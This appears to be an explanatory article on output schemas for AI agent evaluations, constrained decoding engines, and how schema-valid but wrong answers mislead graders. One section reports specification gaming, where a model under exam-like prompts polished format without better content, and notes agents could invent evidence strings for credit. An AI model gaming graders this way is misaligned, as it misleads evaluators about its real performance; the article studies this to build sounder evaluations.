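# Output schemas for AI agent answers, and how valid outputs still mislead graders

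## From an agent's answer to a score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a database query, and then submits an answer or makes a change, such as a booking. Evaluators test agents on tasks whose solutions they already know and pass the output to a grader, which turns it into a score. The grader can be a program, a second language model, or a combination of the two. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with the software that runs it, so the score reflects both.

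Evaluators have good reasons to use a program as the grader. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of such graders. It also says that they lack nuance, are of limited use on more subjective tasks, and are brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. For fixed-form answers, this brittleness is the most important weakness. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, adds that a deterministic check has no sampling variance and doesn't depend on an outside model service, so it can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training calls the grader repeatedly.

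But a program must first find the answer. A colleague would understand "It went with DHL and should have got there on the Thursday", but that reply is hard for a program to grade. Evaluators therefore ask for answers in a fixed, machine-readable form. Product developers do the same because in web navigation, data extraction and tool use, other software reads the model's output before any person does (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*).

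### JSON and JSON Schema

The usual form is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format for data. A JSON value has one of six types: null, boolean, number, string, array or object. An object is an unordered set of named properties, written between braces. For example, `{"carrier": "DHL"}` is an object with one property, named `carrier`, whose value is the string `DHL`. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) defines two objects as equal if they have the same properties with equal values, regardless of order or indentation.

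A JSON Schema is a JSON document that describes which other JSON documents are acceptable. A program called a validator tests an input against the schema and accepts or rejects it. The language is very widely used but has never become a formal internet standard. It has had at least five drafts and no final specification, according to the *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026), approved on 30 April by the IETF, which publishes such standards. Most of the details below come from the 2020-12 draft.

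Take a small task. A company's records show that DHL delivered parcel 4471 on 12 March 2026. An agent with access to those records must report the carrier and the delivery date, and name the record it relied on as evidence. Its answer has to fit this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "carrier": { "enum": ["DHL", "FedEx", "UPS", "unknown"] },
    "delivery_date": { "type": "string" },
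    "evidence": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["carrier", "delivery_date", "evidence"]
}
```

The answer must be an object, all three properties must be present, the carrier must be one of four listed values, and the other two properties must be strings. Six outputs that an agent might plausibly submit:

| Name | Output |
|---|---|
| Right answer | `{"carrier": "DHL", "delivery_date": "2026-03-12", "evidence": "shipments/4471"}` |
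| Wrong date | `{"carrier": "DHL", "delivery_date": "2026-03-21", "evidence": "shipments/4471"}` |
| Placeholders | `{"carrier": "unknown", "delivery_date": "", "evidence": ""}` |
| Two dates | `{"carrier": "DHL", "delivery_date": "2026-03-12 or 2026-03-21", "evidence": "shipments/4471"}` |
| Fenced answer | The right answer, between the lines of three backticks that mark a code block in Markdown |
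| Refusal | `I'm sorry, I can't share shipment records.` |

The first four answers are schema-valid. The fenced answer fails because it starts with backticks, which are not JSON, so a parser that reads the whole output stops at the first character. The refusal isn't JSON either, so it fails in the same way.

### What a schema can express

The schema above is loose, but its author could tighten it with the keywords defined in *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022). These can restrict a value's type, limit it to a list of allowed values, set the smallest and largest number, limit the length of a string or an array, require a text pattern, and specify which properties an object must have. Several of them check less than their names suggest. `required` checks only that a property's name is present, so an empty string satisfies it. The minimum length of a string is zero unless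 the author sets another. A `pattern` is not anchored, so it can match anywhere in the string. For example, a pattern for four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, accepts the two-date output because it contains a date in that format.

The `format` keyword is the most likely to mislead. Under the 2020-12 draft it is by default only an annotation, a note attached to the value, and validators must not enforce it until somebody turns enforcement on. A validator can therefore accept a value that isn't a date under `"format": "date"`, which the schema's author would not expect. The same schema can also accept the placeholders in one evaluation and reject them in another, depending on this setting. Geng and colleagues, for example, validated with format checks enabled. Even when `format` is enforced, it checks only syntax. Wright and colleagues say that nobody should expect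 a validator to send an email or look up whether an address exists.

An anchored date pattern rejects the empty date and the double date, but it accepts the wrong date, as it would `1900-01-01`. Dusseault and colleagues forbid a validation keyword to accept or reject a value based on anything other than the schema and the input. Checking against outside data is possible, but they leave it out of the specification, so a validator can't compare the date with the shipment records. The schema's author could catch the error by making the true date the only allowed value, but the schema would then be an answer key, and agents can normally read the schema.

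The schema also cannot check whether the agent looked anything up or whether its answer fits the question. A pattern can require `evidence` to start with `shipments/` and end in digits, but an agent can write such a string without opening the record. And if the user had asked for the dispatch date, an object with the delivery date would still be valid.

### The steps in between

Between the schema and the score lie several steps, and evaluators often build them as separate pieces of code.

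During generation, the model writes its answer token by token, either with the schema in its instructions or under constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. Validation then parses the output and checks it against the schema's rules. Extraction finds the answer inside the output and turns it into a value the grader can compare, such as the string under `delivery_date`. Some graders extract before they validate, which can change the result. If a parser strips code fences first, the validator receives a clean object and the fenced answer passes.

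Normalisation rewrites the agent's answer and the reference answer into a common form, so that `dhl` matches `DHL` and "12 March 2026" matches `2026-03-12`. Each rule reflects a decision by the person who wrote it. For example, Americans read "03/12/2026" as 12 March and most Europeans read it as 3 December, so whoever writes the date rule has to choose one reading.

Comparison can be strict or loose. *WebChoreArena* (2025), another test of web agents, compares text in three ways: it requires an exact match with the reference, checks whether the reference occurs anywhere in the output, or has a language model (GPT-4o) judge whether the two mean the same thing. *TimeWarp* also uses exact and inclusion matches, compares numbers and lists, and checks that certain strings are absent. The check for absent strings could catch the two-date output, but only if the task's author had anticipated the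 second date.

The score may be pass or fail, or a weighted sum with a threshold. When the grader in *TimeWarp* breaks, it raises an error instead of recording a zero. This is worth copying because it keeps bugs in the evaluator's code from being counted as agent failures.

WebArena-Verified, a revision of a widely used set of web tasks, shows how this works in practice. The *Agent Response Schema* from ServiceNow, the software company that documents the benchmark, requires an object with the type of action performed, a status code such as `SUCCESS` or `NOT_FOUND_ERROR`, an array of results, and an optional error explanation used only for analysis. The audit behind the benchmark, *WebArena Verified*, covered all 812 tasks and replaced substring matching with comparisons that account for data types and normalisation. Exact matching is fair only if the agent knows the expected format, so the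 questions had to change too. In ServiceNow's example, a request for monthly order counts now ends with an instruction to return a list of objects, each with a `month` and a `count`.

### Three graders, six outputs

Suppose three evaluators each grade the parcel task with a different grader. The format-only grader parses the whole output and passes whatever the schema accepts. The lenient grader ignores the schema and searches the raw text for `DHL` and `2026-03-12`. The strict grader parses the whole output, validates it against the schema, and requires the carrier and date to match the reference exactly.

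| Output | Content right? | Format-only | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| Wrong date | no | pass | fail | fail |
| Placeholders | no | pass | fail | fail |
| Two dates | no | pass | pass | fail |
| Fenced answer | yes | fail | pass | fail |
| Refusal | no | fail | fail | fail |
| **Score** | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **1 of 6** |

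(The two-date output counts as wrong because the user asked when the parcel arrived and still does not know.)

None of the graders produces the correct total of two. False credit is a passing score for an output that did not do the task. The format-only grader gives it three times and the lenient grader once. Missed credit is a failing score for an output whose content was right. Both graders that parse the whole output make this error on the fenced answer. The totals hide some of these errors because false and missed credit cancel out. The format-only grader overstates the agent's score by only two, because its one case of missed credit offsets one of its three cases of false credit.

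Whether the fenced answer should fail is debatable. If the instructions demanded bare JSON and the backticks would crash a downstream program, the evaluator can reasonably fail the answer. If the instructions didn't mention fences, the agent lost the point to an unstated rule, and Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Conventions also differ. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) set a code-repair task that required a fenced block and treated text outside it as an error. It scored format and content separately and then together, so a reader can see which one went wrong.

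### The wrong-valid rate

Sorting the outputs by validity and by content gives four cells:

| | Content right | Content wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Schema-valid** | right answer | wrong date, placeholders, two dates |
| **Not schema-valid** | fenced answer | refusal |

The upper right cell holds the outputs that mislead anyone who monitors validity alone. Its share of all outputs is the wrong-valid rate:

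wrong-valid rate = P(valid) − P(valid and right)

For the parcel task, that is 4/6 − 1/6, or one half, which is also the rate of false credit from a format-only grader. The same grader's rate of missed credit is P(right) − P(valid and right), using the left-hand column, which here is 2/6 − 1/6, or one sixth.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports these quantities for small language models. When JSON was requested only in the prompt, 61.5% of outputs were schema-valid and 12.0% were both valid and correct, which gives a wrong-valid rate of 49.5%. Answers were correct in 19.7% of cases, so another 7.7% of outputs contained the right answer in a form the checker could not accept.

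The wrong-valid rate is a share of all outputs. Among Ray's valid outputs alone, about four in five were wrong. The rate can also rise without any answer getting worse. In the parcel task, if a decoder forced the refusal to fit the schema, with `unknown` and two empty strings, the refusal would move from the lower right cell to the upper right, and the rate would rise from three sixths to four sixths. A wrong-valid rate is therefore hard to interpret without the validity rate and the accuracy.

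### Gaming and plain error

Writers on evaluation often call it gaming when an output earns credit even though the model hasn't done the task. Ahmed and colleagues use "specification gaming" in this sense, for outputs that satisfy surface constraints, such as a wrapper or a list structure, but break the substantive ones. The term applies whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone, which readers cannot determine from the output alone.

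Many valid but wrong outputs are ordinary mistakes. In one of Ray's cases, a user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model produces a valid calendar entry with the correct date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept it. Nothing suggests that the error was strategic, but a grader that checks only format would have given a strategic answer the same credit. In the parcel task, the agent might have transposed two digits of the date, or made the date up without opening the records.

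The placeholders are even more ambiguous. If the records held no parcel 4471, `unknown` would be the correct reply. Such cases need not be rare. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models check claims against large databases, labels 23,984 of its 53,368 claims as having too little information to decide. A grader that fails every abstention penalizes honest agents in these cases, but passing every abstention rewards agents for submitting nothing.

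An agent can receive undeserved credit for a right answer. An agent that guessed DHL and 12 March and made up the record number would submit the same characters as one that did the search, and a grader that reads only the output would have to score them the same. To tell them apart, the grader needs evidence from outside the answer. WebArena-Verified includes a log of the agent's network traffic alongside its response, and ServiceNow's *Evaluation* describes separate evaluators for the two. But tasks that only retrieve information, such as the parcel task, may be graded on the response alone.

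Experiments can provide some evidence about motive. Ahmed and colleagues gave one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks under prompts that read like an exam and prompts that read like everyday work. In the code-repair task, the exam wording improved the wrapper but left the content of the repair about the same. They regard this as a textbook case of specification gaming. But a prompt full of references to rubrics may simply lead a model to focus on form, and comparing finished outputs cannot rule that out.

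## How constrained decoding forces valid output

Constrained decoding works while the model is generating output, before a validator can check the finished result. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of short character strings. The surrounding software converts the scores into probabilities, and constrained decoding intervenes just before a sampler draws the next token.

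Constrained decoding needs no retraining, but whoever runs it needs access to the probability of every token at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that API services such as OpenAI's did not release those probabilities, so their customers could not use the method. The large providers now run it on their own servers and offer it as "structured outputs".

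### The decoding loop

Engines differ in their internals, but the procedure is much the same everywhere:

1. **Compile.** The software translates the schema into a regular expression or a grammar, and then into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text and keeps track of what may follow.
2. **Update.** The automaton reads whatever the model has just written.
3. **Mask.** The software works out which tokens could come next and still leave a valid ending within reach. It sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
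4. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one and keep their proportions.
5. **Sample.** The sampler draws a token, the software appends it, and the loop goes back to step 2. The loop stops when the sampler draws the end-of-text token, which is legal only once the output is complete.

Suppose the parcel schema requires a delivery date of four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, and the model has written `2026-` so far. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

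| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `03` | 0.50 | yes | 0.77 |
| `Mar` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `3` | 0.10 | yes | 0.15 |
| `12` | 0.05 | yes | 0.08 |
| `Q1` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The legal tokens had a combined probability of 0.65, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.65 to make them sum to 1. `12` would make the month December, which is wrong but as legal as `03`. Like a validator, the mask has no access to the shipment records.

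Willard and Louf (2023) give a real example of this in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*. They asked GPT2-medium, a small early model, what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, its answer was that he was born near Paris in about 1895. With a pattern that allowed only years beginning with 19, its answer was 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928, so both answers were wrong, although the constraint made the second a correctly formatted year.

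### Finite-state machines

Computing the mask is the slow step. A simple implementation tests every token in the vocabulary each time the model writes one, which means 50,257 tests per step for GPT-2. Willard and Louf avoided this by treating the regular expression as a finite-state machine. The machine has a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state, and a set of accepting states in which the text may end.

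The machine for the date pattern has eleven states on the path to a full date, numbered 0 to 10 by how many characters it has matched. A digit moves it from state 0 to state 1, and a hyphen moves it from state 4 to state 5. State 10 is the only accepting state. After `2026-`, the machine is in state 5. From there, the token `03` moves it to state 7, and the token `03-12` moves it to state 10. The token `Mar` has no transition from state 5.

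Before generation starts, Willard and Louf's method tests every token in the vocabulary from every state and builds an index of the tokens that are legal in each state. It has to try every state because a token can begin in the middle of a pattern. During generation, the software only looks up the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size. Willard and Louf released the method in a Python library called Outlines.

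An index also has to leave out tokens that lead to dead states, because if the mask allowed such a token, generation could never end validly. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state dead if no path leads from it to an accepting state, and live if one does.

### Nesting, and tokens that straddle symbols

A machine with a fixed number of states cannot match brackets nested to an arbitrary depth. The parcel schema has only one level, so a regular expression is enough, and Outlines used regular expressions for JSON schemas when Geng and colleagues tested it. A schema that refers to itself, such as one for a shipment that can contain other shipments, needs a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that can invoke each other or themselves.

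Software follows such a grammar using a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan et al., 2024) gives each rule of the grammar its own small machine. When one rule invokes another, the automaton pushes the return position onto the stack, then pops it when the inner rule ends. Because the stack can grow without limit, there are infinitely many configurations, and software can't compute a mask for each in advance.

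Dong and colleagues found that the legality of most tokens depends only on the top of the stack. These tokens stay within the current rule or open a new one, and XGrammar can compute their legality ahead of time and cache the result. The remaining tokens finish the current rule and continue into the one that invoked it. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there were 1,134 of these. By also working out in advance which strings can follow each rule, the team reduced the number to 120, and XGrammar checks only those while the model is running.

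Such tokens exist because grammars are written in symbols, such as a string, a comma or a brace, while the vocabulary consists of character sequences that were common in text. *SGLang* (2023) describes the mapping between the two as intricate, with no one-to-one correspondence. In the parcel answer, a single token `"}` could close both a string and the whole object. It is legal after the value of `evidence` but illegal after the value of `carrier`, because two required properties are still missing. The quotation mark alone would be legal in both places, so a decoder that checked only the first character would wrongly allow the token after `carrier`.

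Willard and Louf give a similar example from Python. Suppose the model has written `def f`. An ordinary parser, which expects complete text, would treat `f` as the function's name. But the next token might be `oo(`, which extends the name to `foo` and opens the parameter list. The decoder therefore has to allow for `f` being either the whole name or the start of a longer one. A token can also contain only part of a Unicode character, which is why XGrammar's automaton reads bytes.

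Mistakes in this code can silently produce a wrong mask. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents an engine of only about 800 lines of Python and says that other tools often crash or give incorrect outputs.

Constrained decoding slows generation less than it used to. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports throughput close to that of unconstrained generation, using a method that finds all legal tokens in one pass over the parser's stack. Like the original XGrammar, though, it has to process each grammar beforehand. *XGrammar-2* (2026) points out that this suits fixed formats better than applications that send new grammars while the engine is running. An agent whose tools change during a task is one such application.

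### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking guarantees the form, but it also changes which valid answer the model gives. In the date table, the model may have given `3` some probability because it was going to write `2026-3-12`, without the leading zero. The mask allows `3` because a second digit could follow, and then requires that second digit. The month becomes a number from 30 to 39, which the model would be unlikely to write without the mask.

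To state the problem exactly, let *p(v | prefix)* be the probability that the model gives to token *v* after the text so far. Masked sampling draws from

masked(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) · m(v) / Σᵤ p(u | prefix) · m(u)

where *m(v)* is 1 if some valid output begins with the prefix followed by *v*, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The natural alternative is the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs. One would get it by letting the model write freely, discarding every invalid output, and keeping the rest in their original proportions. Let *h(prefix)* be the probability that the model, writing freely from that prefix, ends with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the rule for choosing the next token under this distribution from Bayes' theorem:

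conditioned(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

Masking replaces *h* with 1 for every token that can lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model is to reach one. The two rules agree when every legal token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending, for example when the model nearly always writes valid JSON. They disagree most when the model is likely to choose a token but unlikely to reach a valid ending from it.

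Suppose the shipment records show that DPD delivered the parcel. DPD is not among the four carriers the schema allows, so the best available answer is `unknown`. The model starts the carrier's name with the token `D` with probability 0.9 and with `un` with probability 0.1. After `D`, it would almost always write `PD`, and would write `HL` with probability only 0.01. After `un`, it would write `known` with probability 0.9. Assume it would complete the rest of the object correctly in any case.

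| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Masking | True conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (`D`) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9.1% |
| B (`un`) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 90.9% |

The products add up to 0.099, which is the chance that the unconstrained model writes a valid answer. Dividing each product by 0.099 gives the last column. With masking, the model starts with `D` nine times in ten and then has to continue with `HL`, so the answer is that DHL delivered the parcel. Without masking, the model would have written `DHL` less than 1% of the time. If the software always takes the most probable legal token instead of sampling, the answer is DHL every time.

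Sampling freely and discarding the invalid outputs would give the right proportions here, but it would take about ten attempts per valid answer (1/0.099). For long outputs and strict schemas, the number of attempts can become unmanageable. Computing *h* directly is also impractical, because it would require summing the model's probabilities over every possible valid continuation.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

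Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it wrote about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only `00000` and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. Under masking, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only more zeros.

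Their remedy, an algorithm called ASAp, estimates *h* by repeated sampling. It starts by assuming, as masking does, that every legal token has a chance of 1. For each output it draws, it records the probability the model gave to illegal tokens along the way and lowers its estimates for that path. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the conditioned distribution.

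In the DPD example, one draw that started with `D` would reveal that 99% of the probability after `D` went to illegal tokens. The algorithm would lower its estimate for `D` from 1 to 0.01, and on the next draw it would pick `D` with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. But the first draw would still use ordinary masking, and Park and colleagues concede that the method cannot do better than masking with a single sample. An agent normally submits one answer per task, so it would have to generate and discard several answers before the method improved on masking.

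Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation that the correction requires. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) does this by accepting some distortion. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the sampling rule unchanged and trains the model with the mask applied, rewarding it for complete outputs.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate *h* with a small, simple classifier that is separate from the language model. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and record which ones parse. They then fit the classifier to predict success from the state of the parser, the partly written symbol and the candidate token. Fitting takes at most five minutes. During generation, they use the classifier's estimate to adjust the probability of each legal token.

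They measured the distortion with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Across 14 grammars for small bit-vector formulas, their main variants came four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did. The logistic-regression version took an average of 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp was further from the conditioned distribution than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, although the team had stopped it after 100 samples, before it could converge. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

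These results come from one model with seven billion parameters, and the database test had only four queries. Plain masking came closest to the target on one of them. The classifier's inputs do not include the shipment records, so `D` would get the same correction whether DHL or DPD had delivered the parcel. If most parcels in the training outputs went by DHL, the classifier would rate `D` as safe. Even a perfect correction would only restore the model's original relative probabilities for valid answers, so a model that gave the wrong date the highest probability would still report it.

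### How much of JSON Schema the engines enforce

All of this assumes that the automaton accepts exactly what the schema accepts. To find out how often that holds, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub, Kubernetes configuration files and the signatures of functions that models can call. They tested four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar) and the structured-output services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

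A constrained decoding engine has *declared coverage* of a schema if it processes the schema without rejecting it or crashing. It has *empirical coverage* if its output also passes a validator. *True coverage* would mean that the engine permits every valid output and blocks every invalid one, but no test can establish this because a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs. The *compliance rate* is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, so it measures how often an engine produces valid output for the schemas it accepts.

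The open-source engines all ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which produced one output per schema, with a limit of 40 seconds for compiling and another 40 for generating. Here are the results for the easiest collection, 1,707 function signatures, and for 1,240 GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields each:

| System | Function signatures: declared | Function signatures: empirical | Large GitHub schemas: declared | Large GitHub schemas: empirical |
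|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without constraints | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

For simple schemas, constrained decoding raises the small model's share of valid outputs by only a few percentage points. For large schemas it can triple that share, but even with the best engine, fewer than half of the outputs are valid. Outlines scored low mostly because of timeouts. The two commercial services used different models, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest. They rejected most complicated schemas but were reliable on the few they accepted. On the large schemas, OpenAI's compliance rate was 100%, compared with 41% for XGrammar.

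An evaluator can deal with a rejected schema because the error is visible. It is harder to notice when an engine accepts a schema but lets through data that violates it. Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on 43 categories of the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid data. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 and let invalid data through in 1. Some engines also blocked valid data, including XGrammar in 5 categories and Llamacpp in 18. In a graded task, blocking valid data could stop an agent from writing the right answer.

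An engine that does not enforce a rule can still score well on empirical coverage if the model happens to follow the rule anyway. The ranking should also be read with some caution, since the team released the benchmark through the Guidance project and Guidance came out ahead. The engine versions date from November and December 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. On the function signatures, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model, because it can fill in text that the schema already determines. But Outlines took about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

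*Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a NeurIPS 2025 study, questions whether constrained decoding is worth the engineering effort for JSON. On 9,558 real schemas, it found that popular implementations covered as few as 50%. Letting the model write freely, validating the result and returning any errors to the model covered 95%, typically adding one to three seconds per schema. Some of the gap comes from bugs at token boundaries and from automata that grow too large. Some also comes from rules in real schemas that a context-free grammar cannot express, such as a rule that all items of a list must differ, which requires comparing each item with all the others.

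The study acknowledges that using JSON Schema may favor the feedback method, because models have seen so much JSON Schema in training. The comparison could turn out differently for an obscure format. Both figures count valid outputs, whether or not they are correct.

### What the providers promise

According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which lists supported models up to Claude Opus 5.5, constrained decoding guarantees that responses comply with the schema. Developers can apply it to an agent's final answer or to its tool inputs, where it is called strict tool use. The feature supports only a subset of JSON Schema. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, every object must set `additionalProperties` to false, which forbids unlisted properties, and limits on numbers or string length are not supported.

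So the parcel schema would need one more line before Claude could use it. The decoder also could not enforce a minimum length on the `evidence` field, which an evaluator might set to rule out empty values. Some of Anthropic's programming libraries convert the developer's schema into a supported form before sending it, and then validate the reply. The enforced schema may therefore be looser than the one in the evaluator's code, which is a reason to check replies against the original schema with an independent validator.

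OpenAI has similar restrictions. CodeWords' *OpenAI structured outputs JSON schema*, a vendor's guide, says that strict mode needs every property to be listed as required, and that developers make a field effectively optional by allowing null. Anthropic's Java library also marks every property as required when it derives a schema from a class, even those the developer asked to be optional.

The parcel schema requires `delivery_date` to be a plain string, so an agent that found no date can neither omit the field nor write null. It has to submit an empty string, a remark, or an invented date. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, documentation from a smaller provider, advises developers to define fallbacks for missing data, such as entering 0 for a financial exposure when none applies. A grader that reads only the number cannot distinguish that 0 from a real finding of no exposure.

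Valid output is also not guaranteed when the model refuses. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the model can still refuse an unsafe request, and that the refusal then appears in a separate field. In OpenAI's example, which uses a GPT-4o model from August 2024, the reply has no content, and the stop reason is `stop`, the same as for a normal answer. Grading code that checks only the stop reason would treat the refusal as a finished answer and then have nothing to parse. If an evaluator runs an open-source engine with only the schema, there is no separate refusal field, so even a refusal has to be a valid object.

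The other exception is the token limit. The mask keeps a valid ending possible at every step, but it does not make the model reach one, and a string without a maximum length can go on indefinitely. If the limit cuts the parcel answer off at `{"carrier": "DHL", "delivery_da`, every token was allowed, but the output is not valid JSON. OpenAI guarantees that a reply matches the schema only if it contains no refusal and did not end early. *Structured generation hidden complexity thresholds*, an unsigned third-party page, describes the same two exceptions for Anthropic's service. SubQ tells developers to check for refusals, incomplete replies and truncation before parsing. For an evaluator, this means recording a cut-off answer separately from a wrong one, since a higher token limit might have let it pass.

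## What forced structure does to correctness

In the DPD example, masking turned a model's likely answer into a valid but false one. To find out how much this matters in practice, researchers give the same model the same problems with and without an enforced schema. Their results conflict, partly because the unconstrained condition varies. In some experiments the model answers in ordinary prose, so the comparison measures the combined effect of requesting a format and enforcing it. In others, researchers still ask for JSON and remove only the mask, which isolates the effect of enforcement.

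### The constraint tax

Ray used the second kind of comparison and defined the constraint tax as the accuracy a model loses when a constraint replaces a baseline on the same problems:

tax = max(0, baseline accuracy − constrained accuracy)

If the constraint helps, the tax is zero, and Ray reports the gain separately. A normalised version divides the tax by the baseline accuracy.

The main test used three small models, two from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion. A program generated 1,000 problems with known answers, such as counting the balls in a box after two changes or working out who holds a key after two swaps. Each model answered every problem in five output modes, for 15,000 outputs in total. Three modes asked for plain text, with full reasoning, brief reasoning or only a final line. The fourth used the prompt to request JSON, and the fifth enforced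 a schema with room only for the answer.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The measured loss in accuracy depends on the grader. Accuracy would fall by 8.7 points, or 44% of the baseline, with a grader that can recover answers from malformed JSON, but by only one point with a grader that requires valid JSON, because that grader would already have rejected many of the right answers in the prompt-only mode. The wrong-valid rate jumps mostly because outputs that used to fail visibly now pass validation.

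The biggest loss was in arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. In Ray's results for the prompt-only mode, the models got about 43% of the arithmetic problems right when their JSON was invalid, but only 10% when it was valid. They may have been writing out their working, which would help them get the answer but break the format. The enforced schema left no room for working. In the key-swapping task, though, 98.7% of the prompt-only outputs were already valid, and enforcement still lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%.

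With the schema, SmolLM2's share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose by about 16 points, because it had been poor at writing JSON unaided. The share of valid and correct outputs also rose on the boolean problems, from 27.2% to 33.3%, but that is still a poor score. The final value in those problems is true whenever either input is true, so always answering "true" would be right 75% of the time if the program chose the inputs at random. Accuracy on the other two task families was close to zero in both modes, so the schema could hardly have lowered it.

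Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters also lost accuracy, from 39.0% to 23.7%. The smaller Qwen models gave similar results on two serving engines, but SmolLM2's accuracy depended on the engine.

### The calendar test

In the main suite, some of the changes come from invalid JSON becoming valid. Ray avoided this in a second test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into arguments for a calendar tool. The prompt named the tool and stated the duration, attendee, topic, date and time. Across 200 requests per mode, every output was valid whether or not the engine enforced the schema. A checker then compared the five details with the request, ignoring the event's title.

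91.5% of the calendar entries were correct when only the prompt requested JSON, compared with 48.0% when the schema was enforced, a difference of 43.5 points (95% confidence interval 36 to 51). All 104 failures under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. These failures included the 30-minute meeting that became a 180-minute one.

The schema accepted any whole number of minutes from 1 upwards, so the mask did not rule out the right answer. If the schema had generally made the model worse at understanding the request, there would probably be errors in the other fields too. The errors were concentrated in one field, which looks more like a particular interaction between this model, its tokens and this schema, although Ray's results do not establish the cause.

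Ray, the sole author, used only synthetic tasks and models no larger than three billion parameters. The calendar result comes from one model on one task. Ray says the study does not establish how the tax changes with scale.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

The debate over whether structure hurts correctness began with larger models. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-8B. They compared prose answers with answers in a requested format and with JSON mode, a provider setting meant to produce valid JSON, though not necessarily JSON that follows a particular schema. Format restrictions generally lowered scores on three reasoning tasks: school mathematics, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking shuffled objects. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes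 better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

Kurt replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*, a post on *txt Engineering*, the blog of the company .txt. The company makes the Outlines library, so it has a commercial interest in structured generation. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama-3-8B, and structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all of them: 78% against 77% in mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects.

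Differences in the prompts explain much of the disagreement. One of the JSON-mode prompts Kurt found in the original data told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving the schema. Kurt's own prompt included the schema and a worked example. But Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt had also asked for JSON in the unstructured prompts for two of the tasks. On those tasks, Kurt therefore measured the effect of enforcing the format, while Tam and colleagues had compared structured answers with prose.

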